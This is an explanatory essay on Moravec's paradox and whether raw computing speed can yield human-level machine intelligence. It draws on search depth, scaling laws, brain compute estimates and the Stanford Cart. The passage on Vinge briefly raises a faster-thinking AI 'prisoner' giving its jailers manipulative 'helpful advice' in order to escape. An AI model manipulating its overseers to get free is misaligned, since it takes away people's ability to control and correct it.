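# Does the difficulty of machine perception and movement show that human-level intelligence needs more than speed?

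## The argument and the observation behind it

By 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play a good game of checkers. But no computer could look at a room and walk across it, which most children can do soon after their first birthday. Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) had assumed that once machines had the intellectual skills, the everyday ones would follow quickly. They did not, and this mismatch is now called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Computers have since become millions of times faster. Some people conclude from these two facts that more speed alone will not give a machine human-level intelligence.

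### Early programs and Moravec's paradox

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes several early AI programs in his 1982 essay *Why People Think Computers Can't*. By his account, a 1956 program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon found proofs in mathematical logic, a few of them novel. James Slagle's 1961 program did symbolic calculus well enough to get an A on an MIT exam. Around 1965, Daniel Bobrow's program solved high-school algebra problems stated in English, though not reliably, and with tricks such as guessing that "is" means "equals". Programs that could stack children's blocks and put them away in boxes came only around 1970. Minsky singles out Terry Winograd's, which needed about a thousand fragments of knowledge, compared with about a hundred for Slagle's calculus program.

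In the late 1960s Minsky and Seymour Papert combined a mechanical hand, a television camera and a computer into a robot meant to build towers of blocks. According to *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, the robot needed programs to find the edges of the blocks in the camera picture, to recognise its own hand there, to feel with its fingertips whether a block was where it appeared to be, and to check after each step that it had worked. This took several years and hundreds of small programs. One problem was how to stop the robot from reusing a block that was already holding up the tower, a mistake few adults would think to warn anyone about. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Skills we use without attention feel simple because we don't notice the work they involve, so a researcher who judges difficulty by feel will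 often get it backwards.

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) gives much the same account. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The best control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and they often failed completely. More speed would help a robot that succeeds after three hours, but a robot that would fail however long it ran needs something else, so it matters a good deal for the argument below which of these was typical. The contrast with reasoning remained in 1991, when Carnegie Mellon University had two desk-sized computers that played grandmaster-level chess if somebody typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

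The paradox takes its name from Moravec (1988), who wrote in *Mind Children* that it is comparatively easy to get adult performance out of computers on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had far longer to work on seeing and moving than on reasoning. In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker summed up the lesson of thirty-five years of AI research as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". Pinker's easy problems were recognising a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, notes that machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but matched people at marking out each cat in a photograph only in the 2010s.

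It is doubtful that this is a general law. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), an essay on the site AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as telling how bright a picture is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers find neither sort interesting. If both are left out, the remaining tasks are bound to be easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. This criticism of the general law seems right, but the argument about speed requires only that certain skills stayed out of reach while machines got faster.

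### Programs, operations and neural networks

A program is a list of instructions for a computer, and an operation is one elementary step in carrying them out, such as adding two numbers, comparing them, or fetching one from memory. A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness at one point. To brighten a picture of a million points, a program adds an amount to each of the million numbers, so a machine that performs a million operations per second needs about a second for the additions. A machine's raw speed is the number of operations it performs per second, whatever program it runs. Compute is the total number of operations used for a task, however long they take.

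If a machine's raw speed doubles, the same program on the same input gives the same answer in half the time, so a wrong answer is still wrong. Most of the argument's intuitive appeal comes from this observation, but the observation has two limits. First, some tasks have a deadline. A robot that is tipping over needs its correction within a fraction of a second, and a correct answer after that is useless. Second, people with a faster machine can switch to methods that were too slow to be practical before.

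People wrote both the instructions and the knowledge into the early programs. Slagle could do this for calculus because its rules are in textbooks, but nobody can write down the rules they use to recognise a cat.

A neural network gets around this. It is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and each unit does a small sum. It takes in some numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, multiplies each by an adjustable number (a weight), and adds up the results. In a common design it then replaces a negative total with zero:

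y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the weights and b is one more adjustable number. The output y goes to other units, layer after layer. A network for recognising cats takes in the brightness values of a photograph and outputs a score for "cat".

What the network does depends almost entirely on its weights, which are set by training. Training starts from random weights, so the first scores are meaningless. The training program feeds in a photograph that a person has labelled, compares the network's score with the label, and works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and goes on to the next photograph. After very many rounds, the network can often label photographs that were not in the training set. Robots often train by trial and error instead, which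 is called reinforcement learning. The robot, or a simulation of it, tries out actions, and those that earn a higher score become more likely. A learned system is any program whose behaviour comes from data or from trial and error in one of these ways, rather than from rules that people wrote by hand.

Speed therefore matters both when a learned system is trained and when it runs, and training takes far more operations. A faster computer can run an existing network in less time, but it can also train a larger network on more examples, and that network may give better answers.

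### The argument in five steps

1. Computers became vastly faster.
2. Everyday perception and movement stayed out of their reach all the same.
3. So these skills need something besides speed.
4. Human-level intelligence includes these skills, or rests on the same kind of processing.
5. So human-level intelligence will not come from adding speed in proportion.

Steps 1 and 2 date back at least to *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976). Moravec wrote that thirty years of work had made computers vastly more capable, yet human performance in most areas seemed as elusive as ever, and the most disappointing results were in seeing, hearing and common sense. He concluded that the machines were still far too slow, which is the opposite of step 3.

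So step 3 does not follow from the first two steps alone. It also assumes that, if lack of speed was the problem, speed had increased enough to produce a noticeable improvement. Similarly, if the water in a very large pot doesn't boil after someone triples the fire, it might still boil with more heat.

Step 1 also has a problem as history. Moravec estimated in 1991 that machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. But according to his *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million operations per second from the mid-1950s until about 1990, though they became much cheaper. When their speed began to rise, robots began to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances. If this is accurate, the failures of the 1960s, 70s and 80s are weak evidence for step 3, because the computers used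 in those attempts had barely sped up. Moravec had argued for the importance of computing power since the 1970s, so he had a stake in this account.

Step 3 also leaves open what the missing "something" is, and people who accept the step give different answers. The biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb thinks it is knowledge of the brain. In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, Loeb (2015) complains that futurologists count how many transistors would match the brain's neurons, while neuroscientists keep finding that a single neuron does vastly more than a transistor. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, make a more recent version of the argument, about data. They start from robot policies, the functions that turn a robot's sensor readings into its next motor command. Some of these policies have trained on more than a million recorded movements from dozens of robots, yet they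 still fail at things a seven-year-old does, such as opening an unfamiliar drawer or catching a toy in flight. "Scale alone cannot explain the gap", they write, since the child has had one body and seven years. They attribute the difference to how the nervous system is organised. This is step 3 with training examples in place of operations per second. The two claims are easy to confuse, but one could be true and the other false.

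Step 4 joins two different claims with an "or". If human-level intelligence means being able to do everything a person can do, then it includes walking by definition, and the conclusion is true of robots, but we learn little from it about a machine that only writes and reasons. The other claim, that intelligence in general rests on the same kind of processing as perception and movement, is much stronger and could be false. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) rejects it, arguing that something could be intelligent with no knowledge of the physical world. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) questions whether success at vision, speech recognition and navigation should count as human-level intelligence. Anyone who shares both doubts will think that a robot's trouble with a drawer is little evidence of how far machines are from human intelligence.

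The conclusion, step 5, does not rule out human-level intelligence in machines or imply that it is far off. Someone could accept all five steps and still expect it next year, from better ideas or better data.

### The usual examples and the standard reply

Three skills come up often in this debate. Walking is the standard example of movement, because a person on two legs is always close to falling and corrects their balance while talking about something else. Another is locating a sound. People turn towards a voice in the dark without knowing that their brains have compared signals reaching the two ears less than a thousandth of a second apart. The third, completing a partly seen scene, shows how much perception adds to what the senses deliver. Someone looking at a cat behind a picket fence sees a whole cat, although only strips of it are visible and those strips alone would fit many other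 shapes.

The standard reply is that step 2 is out of date because learned systems now do all of these things. The change is clearest in vision. Computer vision was a stock example of Moravec's paradox, as Narayanan notes, but people stopped citing it after 2012 and 2013, when neural networks with many layers sharply improved object recognition. As late as 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* listed holding a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, along with walking down a crowded sidewalk, and Pinker had listed "answering a question" beside lifting a pencil. Language models now hold conversations and answer questions for many people every day.

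The reply clearly weakens step 2, but its effect on step 3 is less obvious. If machines learned to see because researchers replaced hand-written rules with training, then something besides raw speed had been missing. But Narayanan adds that the main scientific ideas behind these networks were largely in place by the 1980s. On this account, a lack of speed delayed the breakthrough until researchers began to run the networks on graphics processors, chips that perform very many operations at once.

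The reply is also incomplete. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) observes that AI systems pass medical licensing exams and write software, while the most capable robot in a typical home is a vacuum cleaner that bumps into the furniture and regularly needs rescuing. Gaps also remain in vision, where the reply is strongest. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of what people grasp at a glance in pictures, includes an image of a small robot lying upside down with its wheels in the air. People answered that somebody has to flip it over, but GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's 2026 model, answered that to move, the robot would need power and a program to turn its wheels.

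## What it would mean for intelligence to scale with speed

The argument concludes that human-level intelligence will not come from adding speed in proportion. Adding speed can mean at least three things: running the same program faster, letting a program search through more possibilities before it answers, or spending more compute on training, which produces a different program. "In proportion" means that twice the speed or compute gives twice the ability. This assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that can double, which is doubtful. Even on a simple measure such as a chess rating or an error rate, more search and more training don't give proportional returns. Running the same program faster does, but only in the number of answers per hour.

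### Running the same program faster

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman machine in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). "Weak superhumanity" is a mind equal to a human's but running faster. Vinge took it seriously as a danger, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would have years to come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind, and Vinge suggested that speed alone does not produce one. He asked readers to imagine running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that even a thousand years of "doggy living" would produce any human insight. He added that the outcome might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first.

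In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) argued against the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence. He was answering people who pointed out that silicon is much faster than brain tissue and kept getting faster. Walsh replied that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He also quoted Pinker's 2008 remark that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Walsh did expect machines to overtake people within 30 or 40 years, and he granted that faster computers had helped AI, partly by letting researchers train on more data.

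Speed looks much more powerful if the mind can already do the task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do whatever a human mind can do, only much faster. His example, from a passage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), is a software copy of a human brain. At 10,000 times normal speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, since four hours times 10,000 is about four and a half years. The copy's output scales linearly with speed, but it writes the same thesis the person would have written. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists "quality superintelligence" separately, for a mind that can do intellectual tasks people in practice cannot do at all. In Bostrom's view, the first form could lead to the second, because a very fast mind could spend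 its extra time designing a better one. This presumably requires some engineering ability to begin with, so speeding up a dog's mind would not be enough.

A slow-run test checks whether speed is what a machine lacks by removing the time limit and seeing whether the program ever gets the task right. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) describes how American weather forecasters use a version of this test. To find out whether a computer twice as fast would improve a forecast, they let a calculation that normally has to finish in one hour run for two. If a task takes N operations and the deadline is T seconds away, a machine needs a raw speed of at least N/T operations per second. But if the program would give the wrong answer even after a century, no raw speed is enough, and something else is missing.

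The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, gives several replies to the dog argument. One is that IQ tests are timed, so a faster mind would score higher. It would, but only up to the score it could have got with no time limit. Another is that Intel's 286 processor, a chip from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if it were sped up. That may well be right, but the 286 would then pass the slow-run test, because the same program could transcribe a recording correctly overnight, whereas no dog has been found that can play chess even slowly.

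Yampolskiy's best reply is that nobody has done the experiment. A dog that lived for a thousand years would keep learning, so its mind would change, and Yampolskiy thinks it might come to play a decent game. When critics object that dogs lack the necessary brain structures, he answers that some people who are missing most of their brain have near-normal abilities. Those were human brains, so this is weak evidence about dogs. Speeding up a learner also raises a practical difficulty. Bostrom notes that at 10,000 times normal speed, a falling teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet. A dog living that fast in the ordinary world would spend nearly all its time waiting for something to happen, and would get no more experience per day than any other dog.

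I think the example shows less than Walsh wanted it to. Speed cannot give a mind an ability that it would lack even with unlimited time. But the example doesn't help us decide whether the robots of the 1970s lacked such an ability, like the dog, or were only too slow, like the 286.

### Searching longer

Many programs give better answers when they have more time, because they can search more possibilities. A chess program tries each possible move, then each reply, and so on, and scores the positions it reaches. Thompson and colleagues give an example in which each player always has ten possible moves. Looking four moves ahead then means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million, so a machine a hundred times faster can look two moves further ahead in the same time.

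The general rule is simple. With b choices at each step, looking d steps ahead takes b^d positions. A machine that can examine N positions in the available time therefore reaches a depth of

d = log N / log b

and a machine n times faster reaches

log(nN) / log b = d + log n / log b

If a machine plans by checking every possible sequence of moves, with b options at each step, making it n times faster lets it look log n / log b steps further ahead, however fast it was before. A typical chess position offers about 35 moves, so a thousandfold speed-up adds log 1,000 / log 35, or about 1.9 steps, and a millionfold speed-up adds about 3.9. The gain is smaller for movement. If a robot has ten joints, and each can bend, straighten or stay still at each moment, there are 3^10, or 59,049, combinations per moment, and a thousandfold speed-up doesn't let it plan even one more moment ahead.

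Yet computers became far better than people at chess, and speed had a lot to do with it. Thompson and colleagues collected chess programs from 1957 to 2019, over which time the computing power they used grew about a hundred-millionfold. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating. A player with that lead can expect to score about 80% against the weaker one. For Go, the gain was 246 points. Programs also improved over those years, so some of this gain may be due to better ideas. But the team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, had estimated a similar gain of about 200 points for a tenfold increase in speed.

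Each tenfold increase in speed adds about the same number of points, so steady improvement requires speed to keep multiplying, as it did for much of the twentieth century. Walsh warns that such returns may run out, because if every improvement is half the size of the last, the total never more than doubles. Yampolskiy answers that some shrinking gains add up without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does. Gains from search also add up without limit, at least until the program has examined the whole game, but each further step in chess takes 35 times as much computation as the one before.

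Better ideas can reduce the computation a chess program needs to look further ahead. With a method called alpha-beta pruning, a program stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already found. Pruning halves the exponent, according to *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought. The computation needed still grows exponentially, but a thousandfold speed-up now lets the program look nearly four steps further ahead instead of two. Thompson and colleagues also cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 desktop machine, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more hardware.

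Language models can also search, in a looser sense, by writing out long reasoning before they answer. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it published a chart showing that accuracy at competition mathematics rose by roughly the same amount each time the compute per answer was multiplied by a given factor. Forethought compares this with brute force, in which researchers run a model hundreds or thousands of times on a problem and keep the best answer. The two curves have much the same shape between about 20% and 80% correct.

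Brute force is practical only if checking whether an answer is right takes little computation, and this requirement is a serious obstacle for perception. In chess, the rules define checkmate, so a program can check for it by applying them. A program looking at a photograph could try every noun in the dictionary as a label, but it would already need to be able to recognise cats to pick "cat".

### Spending more compute on training

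Training is the most important case for the argument, because the program that comes out of it may have new abilities, and it is also the best measured. For language models the usual measure of error is the loss. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. A scaling law is a curve fitted to such measurements, usually a power law:

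L = E + K·C^(−a)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and K and a are constants fitted to data. E is the irreducible error, which remains however large C becomes, since nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The rest, L − E, is the reducible error. Multiplying compute by n multiplies the reducible error by n^(−a). If a is 0.05, ten times the compute leaves 10^(−0.05), or about 89%, of the reducible error. Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

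The figure of 0.05 comes from Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who published the first well-known scaling laws for language models in 2020. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) calls these returns extremely poor, which they are by the usual standards of computer science. But *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the law became influential because it held over many orders of magnitude, so companies could use small, cheap models to predict how a very expensive one would perform. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that performance also depends on how trainers divide compute between the size of the network and the amount of training text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of word pieces in the training text, so a network a quarter of the size can train on four times as much text with the same compute.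 Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, did better than Gopher, which had 280 billion.

More recent work has raised estimates of a considerably. Kaplan's group fitted its curve without the term E. If part of the loss can never fall, the total falls more slowly than the reducible part, so leaving out E makes the exponent look too small. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that this mistake can shrink an exponent by more than half. From Hoffmann's data they got values of a between 0.16 and 0.18, which means that ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible error, and halving it takes roughly 50 to 80 times the compute instead of a million. They put E at about 1.82, and only the loss above that is halved, so a model with a loss of 2.02 would get down to 1.92.

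The exponent also depends on the subject matter. *Predict before you train* (2026) studied networks that classify sprays of particles from collisions, and fitted exponents of 0.225 for network size and 0.059 for the amount of data, compared with 0.34 and 0.28 for Chinchilla. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that if trainers divide compute between the two in the best way, the exponents α and β combine into a = αβ/(α + β). For the particle data, a is about 0.047, so halving the error would again take more than a million times the compute.

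*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes these curves as local empirical models, and they should not be treated as laws of nature. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 survey that found published estimates hard to reproduce and those built from small models unreliable. A power law is also not a sign of intelligence, since Barkeshli and colleagues got one by training small networks to predict a random walk around a randomly connected graph.

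Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, as pruning does in chess. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) changed the rule that adjusts the weights during training, and found that the standard rule needed up to 1.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss. With an exponent of 0.16, a 1.4-fold saving removes about 5% of the reducible error. But such savings accumulate. Forethought cites estimates that the compute used in training grew fourfold a year while better methods cut the amount needed by a factor of three, for a combined twelvefold increase in effective compute. At the same exponent, this would remove about a third of the reducible error every year.

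Reinforcement learning, which many robots depend on, may give even poorer returns. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord compared OpenAI's reasoning models and found that reinforcement-learning compute typically had to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from letting a model run 100 times longer. These were language models on written tests, so the ratio may be quite different for a robot learning to walk.

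Step 5 is therefore correct about training if it means only that ability does not grow in proportion to compute. But few people who expect a lot from scaling believe otherwise. They expect compute to keep multiplying. A shortage of money, electricity or data would threaten that expectation more than the shape of the curve does.

### How a smooth curve can hide sudden gains

The loss can fall smoothly while success at some task stays near zero for a long time and then climbs. This happens when the task is a series of steps that must all succeed. If each step fails independently with probability ε, the chance of completing k steps is (1 − ε)^k. The table below applies this formula to an imaginary task of 50 steps. The error per step starts at 10% and falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.16.

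| Training compute | Error per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1× | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10× | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| 100× | 4.8% | 8.6% |
| 1,000× | 3.3% | 19% |
| 10,000× | 2.3% | 31% |
| 100,000× | 1.6% | 45% |

The error per step falls about sixfold, while the chance of success rises almost ninetyfold. In twenty tries each, the first system would most likely have no successes and the last about nine.

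Tests of real language models show a similar pattern. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that −ln(pass rate) follows a power law in training compute. A chain of k steps, each with error rate ε, would produce this pattern. For small ε, −ln((1 − ε)^k) is close to kε, so if ε follows a power law, −ln(pass rate) does too. The online post *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* uses the same reasoning to defend heavy spending on compute. It argues that most of the economic value is in long tasks, where a small gain per step matters a great deal.

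This matters for step 3, which assumes that extra speed would have produced a noticeable improvement if speed had been the problem. Building a tower of blocks takes a long chain of seeing, reaching and gripping, so anyone who counted only finished towers could have missed progress in the separate actions. But this defends the speed explanation only if those actions were improving. The scaling laws above describe learned systems, whereas a hand-written program from 1970 made the same mistakes on a faster machine unless its programmers used the extra speed to run a better method.

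### The hundred-step argument

The human brain manages perception with very slow parts. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, yet a person can recognise a familiar object in about half a second. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982) that if one step takes five milliseconds, half a second has room for only 100 steps in a row. AI programs of the time took millions. The brain must therefore recognise objects by doing an enormous number of things at once, in a short series of stages, rather than working through a long sequence of operations as a chess program does.

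The argument applies only to the time between seeing and recognising, not to the years of learning that shaped the connections or to slow deliberation. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes has time for more than 100,000 steps. The argument also leaves open how much a neuron does in one step. If Loeb is right that a neuron does vastly more than a transistor, a hundred neural steps could correspond to many more steps in a machine.

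Even so, it is strong evidence that perception does not depend on fast steps. Computers have had much faster steps than neurons for decades, and if that were the main requirement, they should have been able to see long ago. But perception may still need a lot of compute, because a machine that performs one operation at a time has to do all the brain's parallel work in sequence. Suppose, for illustration, that recognising an object takes a billion neurons, each combining a thousand inputs at each of 100 steps. That is 10^14 multiplications. At a million operations per second, the speed that Moravec says AI researchers were limited to until about 1990, processing one photograph would take about three years. A researcher in 1975 could therefore have written the right program and had no practical way to test it.

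## Computing power or ideas: the dispute over machine vision

In May 1976 Hans Moravec was a graduate student at Stanford University's artificial intelligence laboratory, trying to make a computer see well enough to steer a robot. His adviser was John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s. Both knew how poorly the vision programs of the day worked, but they drew nearly opposite conclusions. Moravec thought the laboratory's computer was about a million times too slow. McCarthy thought it might already be fast enough if somebody knew how to program it. Step 3 of the argument, that perception needs something besides speed, matches McCarthy's view.

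### Moravec's estimates

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated how many simple operations the human visual system performs on whole pictures each second. One such operation subtracts from each point's brightness the average brightness of the points around it, which makes edges stand out. The optic nerve, which runs from the eye to the brain, has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated it as carrying a picture of a million points. The part of the brain that processes the picture is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of nerve cells that performs one simple operation, so he assumed that it performs about a thousand operations on each picture. At ten pictures a second, this comes to 10,000 operations per second, each on a million points.

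The laboratory's PDP-10, then the standard computer for AI research, needed at least ten seconds for one such operation on a picture of 256 by 256 points, even with carefully hand-written code. A million points would take about sixteen times as long, or 160 seconds. The shortfall is

10,000 operations per second × 160 seconds per operation = 1.6 million

Moravec then allowed that a program might not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture, and cut the figure to 100,000. He also made a separate calculation for the whole brain, treating each of 40 billion neurons as a switch that can change a thousand times a second, and again got about a million. He expected falling prices to close the gap in about ten years.

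The doubtful step in Moravec's argument is the figure of a thousand operations. He assumed that the deeper layers of the visual brain do the same sort of work as the first few, and about as efficiently. He could name a few of the operations, such as finding edges and detecting motion, but nobody could have listed all thousand.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started instead from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood fairly well what it does. It makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated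 that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec used computer chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, its special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his estimate for a whole brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But he had no independent evidence for that fraction, so the check is weak.

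The estimates also depend heavily on how researchers scale up from a small piece of brain to the whole. In his 2004 account of his own predictions, Moravec recalls estimating about 10^12 operations per second in 1974, 10^13 in the mid-1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. He got the last tenfold increase by comparing the brain with the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Sandberg and others, 1998), Anders Sandberg instead counted about 10^14 links between small columns of cells in the cortex, each carrying about 100 signals a second, and arrived at 10^16. Moravec replied that counting signals is a poor guide, because the same useful result may take many signals in one structure and few in another.

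More recent figures cover the same range. Erdil multiplies 100 trillion connections between neurons by 1 to 100 firings per second, which gives 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second. A single H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022 and has since surpassed, has a similar raw speed. Moravec had forecast that home computers would reach 10^14 operations per second before 2030, and their fastest graphics cards now do about that much arithmetic.

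Such totals can overstate the useful speed of a machine that does its operations in parallel. In 1992 Moravec tried to run a robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 on his desktop computer, because the processors lost so much time passing data to each other.

Even so, if machines lacked only speed, chips like these should have let them match people. Erdil estimates that a brain performs 10^23 to 10^25 operations in thirty years, and points out that the largest AI systems now use more compute than that, and much more data. He concludes that where people still do better, the brain must be using better methods. McCarthy made a similar argument in 1976.

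### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy replied to Moravec's essay in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a computer file dated seventeen days after it. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. He also rejected as "simply false" Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known.

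Something close to the experiment McCarthy imagined has since taken place. A PDP-10 performed about a million operations per second, and an H100 performs about 10^15, a billion times as many. The old vision programs would be no more accurate on the newer chip, but McCarthy was talking about the ideas of 1976, so he would presumably have allowed researchers to write new programs that used the extra power. As Narayanan notes, the methods that eventually worked were largely in place by the 1980s, so McCarthy's doubt was probably justified, though only by a decade or so.

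McCarthy's best objection used Moravec's own figures, by which the brain applies 1,000 operations to each picture and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each operation. A PDP-10 should therefore take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process one picture. The KL-10, a newer model, would need 32,000 seconds, or just under nine hours. McCarthy remarked that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture.

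The slow-run test can be applied to describing a photograph, because the task has no deadline. With the right program, Moravec could have left the machine running over a weekend to produce a correct description of the scene. He had no such program, so something other than running speed was missing.

However, the test supports only part of what McCarthy believed. He also wrote that the computers of 1976, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. The failure of every existing program can show that ideas were missing without showing that the machines were fast enough for better ones. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

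McCarthy held to his view for decades. In *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?* (2007), he wrote that he thought the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He also thought that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to match a person, its programmers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. He compared competitive computer chess to geneticists' breeding fruit flies for racing. No success of a faster machine could count against his view, since he would take the extra computation as a sign of missing understanding. Efficient understanding is therefore a reasonable goal for a science of intelligence, but a poor way to predict which machines will work.

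### A robot that needed five hours to cross a room

Moravec's robot, the Stanford Cart, comes close to a real slow-run test. It was a wheeled platform with a television camera, and a KL-10 controlled it by radio. Moravec (1983), in *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover*, describes what it did at each stop:

1. The camera slid along a half-metre track and took nine pictures.
2. The program picked out about 30 distinctive patches in the middle picture, such as corners, and looked for the same patches in the other eight.
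3. It worked out the distance to each patch from how far the patch shifted between pictures, because near things shift more than far ones.
4. It planned a path around everything it had found, drove the Cart less than a metre, and started again.

The Cart took 10 to 15 minutes to travel each metre and five hours to cover a course of about 20 metres. On one indoor run, it steered around a chair, a cardboard solid and a cardboard tree before it reached a cluttered wall. On another, it found a short cut that Moravec hadn't planned for, but he had to stop the run because the battery was low and other people needed the computer. Two other indoor runs failed early because the program didn't detect a cardboard tree. Outdoors, the Cart lost track of its position and hit an obstacle. A short description headed *Stanford Cart in 1979* calls the Cart's maps "barely adequate" and reports blunders every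 few tens of metres.

These failures had different causes, and more speed would have directly fixed only some of them. The program never missed a chair in the tests, but it missed plain white cardboard shapes about half the time, because a blank surface has no distinctive patches to track. A faster computer would not have helped with that. Outdoors, the calculation took so long that shadows moved by up to half a metre between one stop and the next. Because the program often tracked the edges of shadows, slowness made its answers wrong as well as late. The slow-run test works for photographs, but it can make a robot look less capable than its program is.

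The Cart's errors about its own position came mainly from what Moravec later called a trivial bug. After each move, the program discarded patches that it seemed to have matched wrongly, but it did not use its own prediction of how far the Cart had gone. When he added the prediction and ran the program on the stored pictures from the outdoor run, almost all the position errors disappeared, without a faster computer. But he made this change only after the filmed runs. He reports that the length of the runs and the little time available for testing had left many possible improvements untried, and he blamed the long experiments mainly on the lack of computing power. A machine a thousand times faster would have done ten minutes of calculation in 0.6 seconds, and he could have tried dozens of changes on the stored pictures in an afternoon.

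### Slow machines and slow discovery

Moravec had already made this point in general terms in his 1976 essay, using aeroplanes as the example. He wrote that flight is extremely difficult with a weak engine, but that with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. People with a strong engine can build clumsy aeroplanes that stay up and then improve the wings by experiment, whereas people without one have to work out an almost perfect design on paper first. Moravec thought that AI researchers were like designers with a weak engine. They were looking for methods that needed little enough computation for their machines, even where there was no evidence that any such method existed. With more power, they could have tried competing schemes and kept the ones that worked.

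This is a better answer to McCarthy than the claim about brute force, because it explains why researchers were slow to find the ideas that were missing. It also means that letting an old program run for a week isn't enough to show that speed doesn't matter. The run would show whether that program works, but not which programs people would have written if each trial had taken a second.

Moravec's 1998 paper gives some evidence that computing power limited machine vision. Programs that find three-dimensional objects in a cluttered bin took about an hour on a 10-MIPS computer, so he estimated that practical use would need 10,000 MIPS, enough to do the same work in about four seconds. He was in effect using slow runs to predict what faster machines would do. He had no data for much harder tasks because, as he put it, "research careers are too short".

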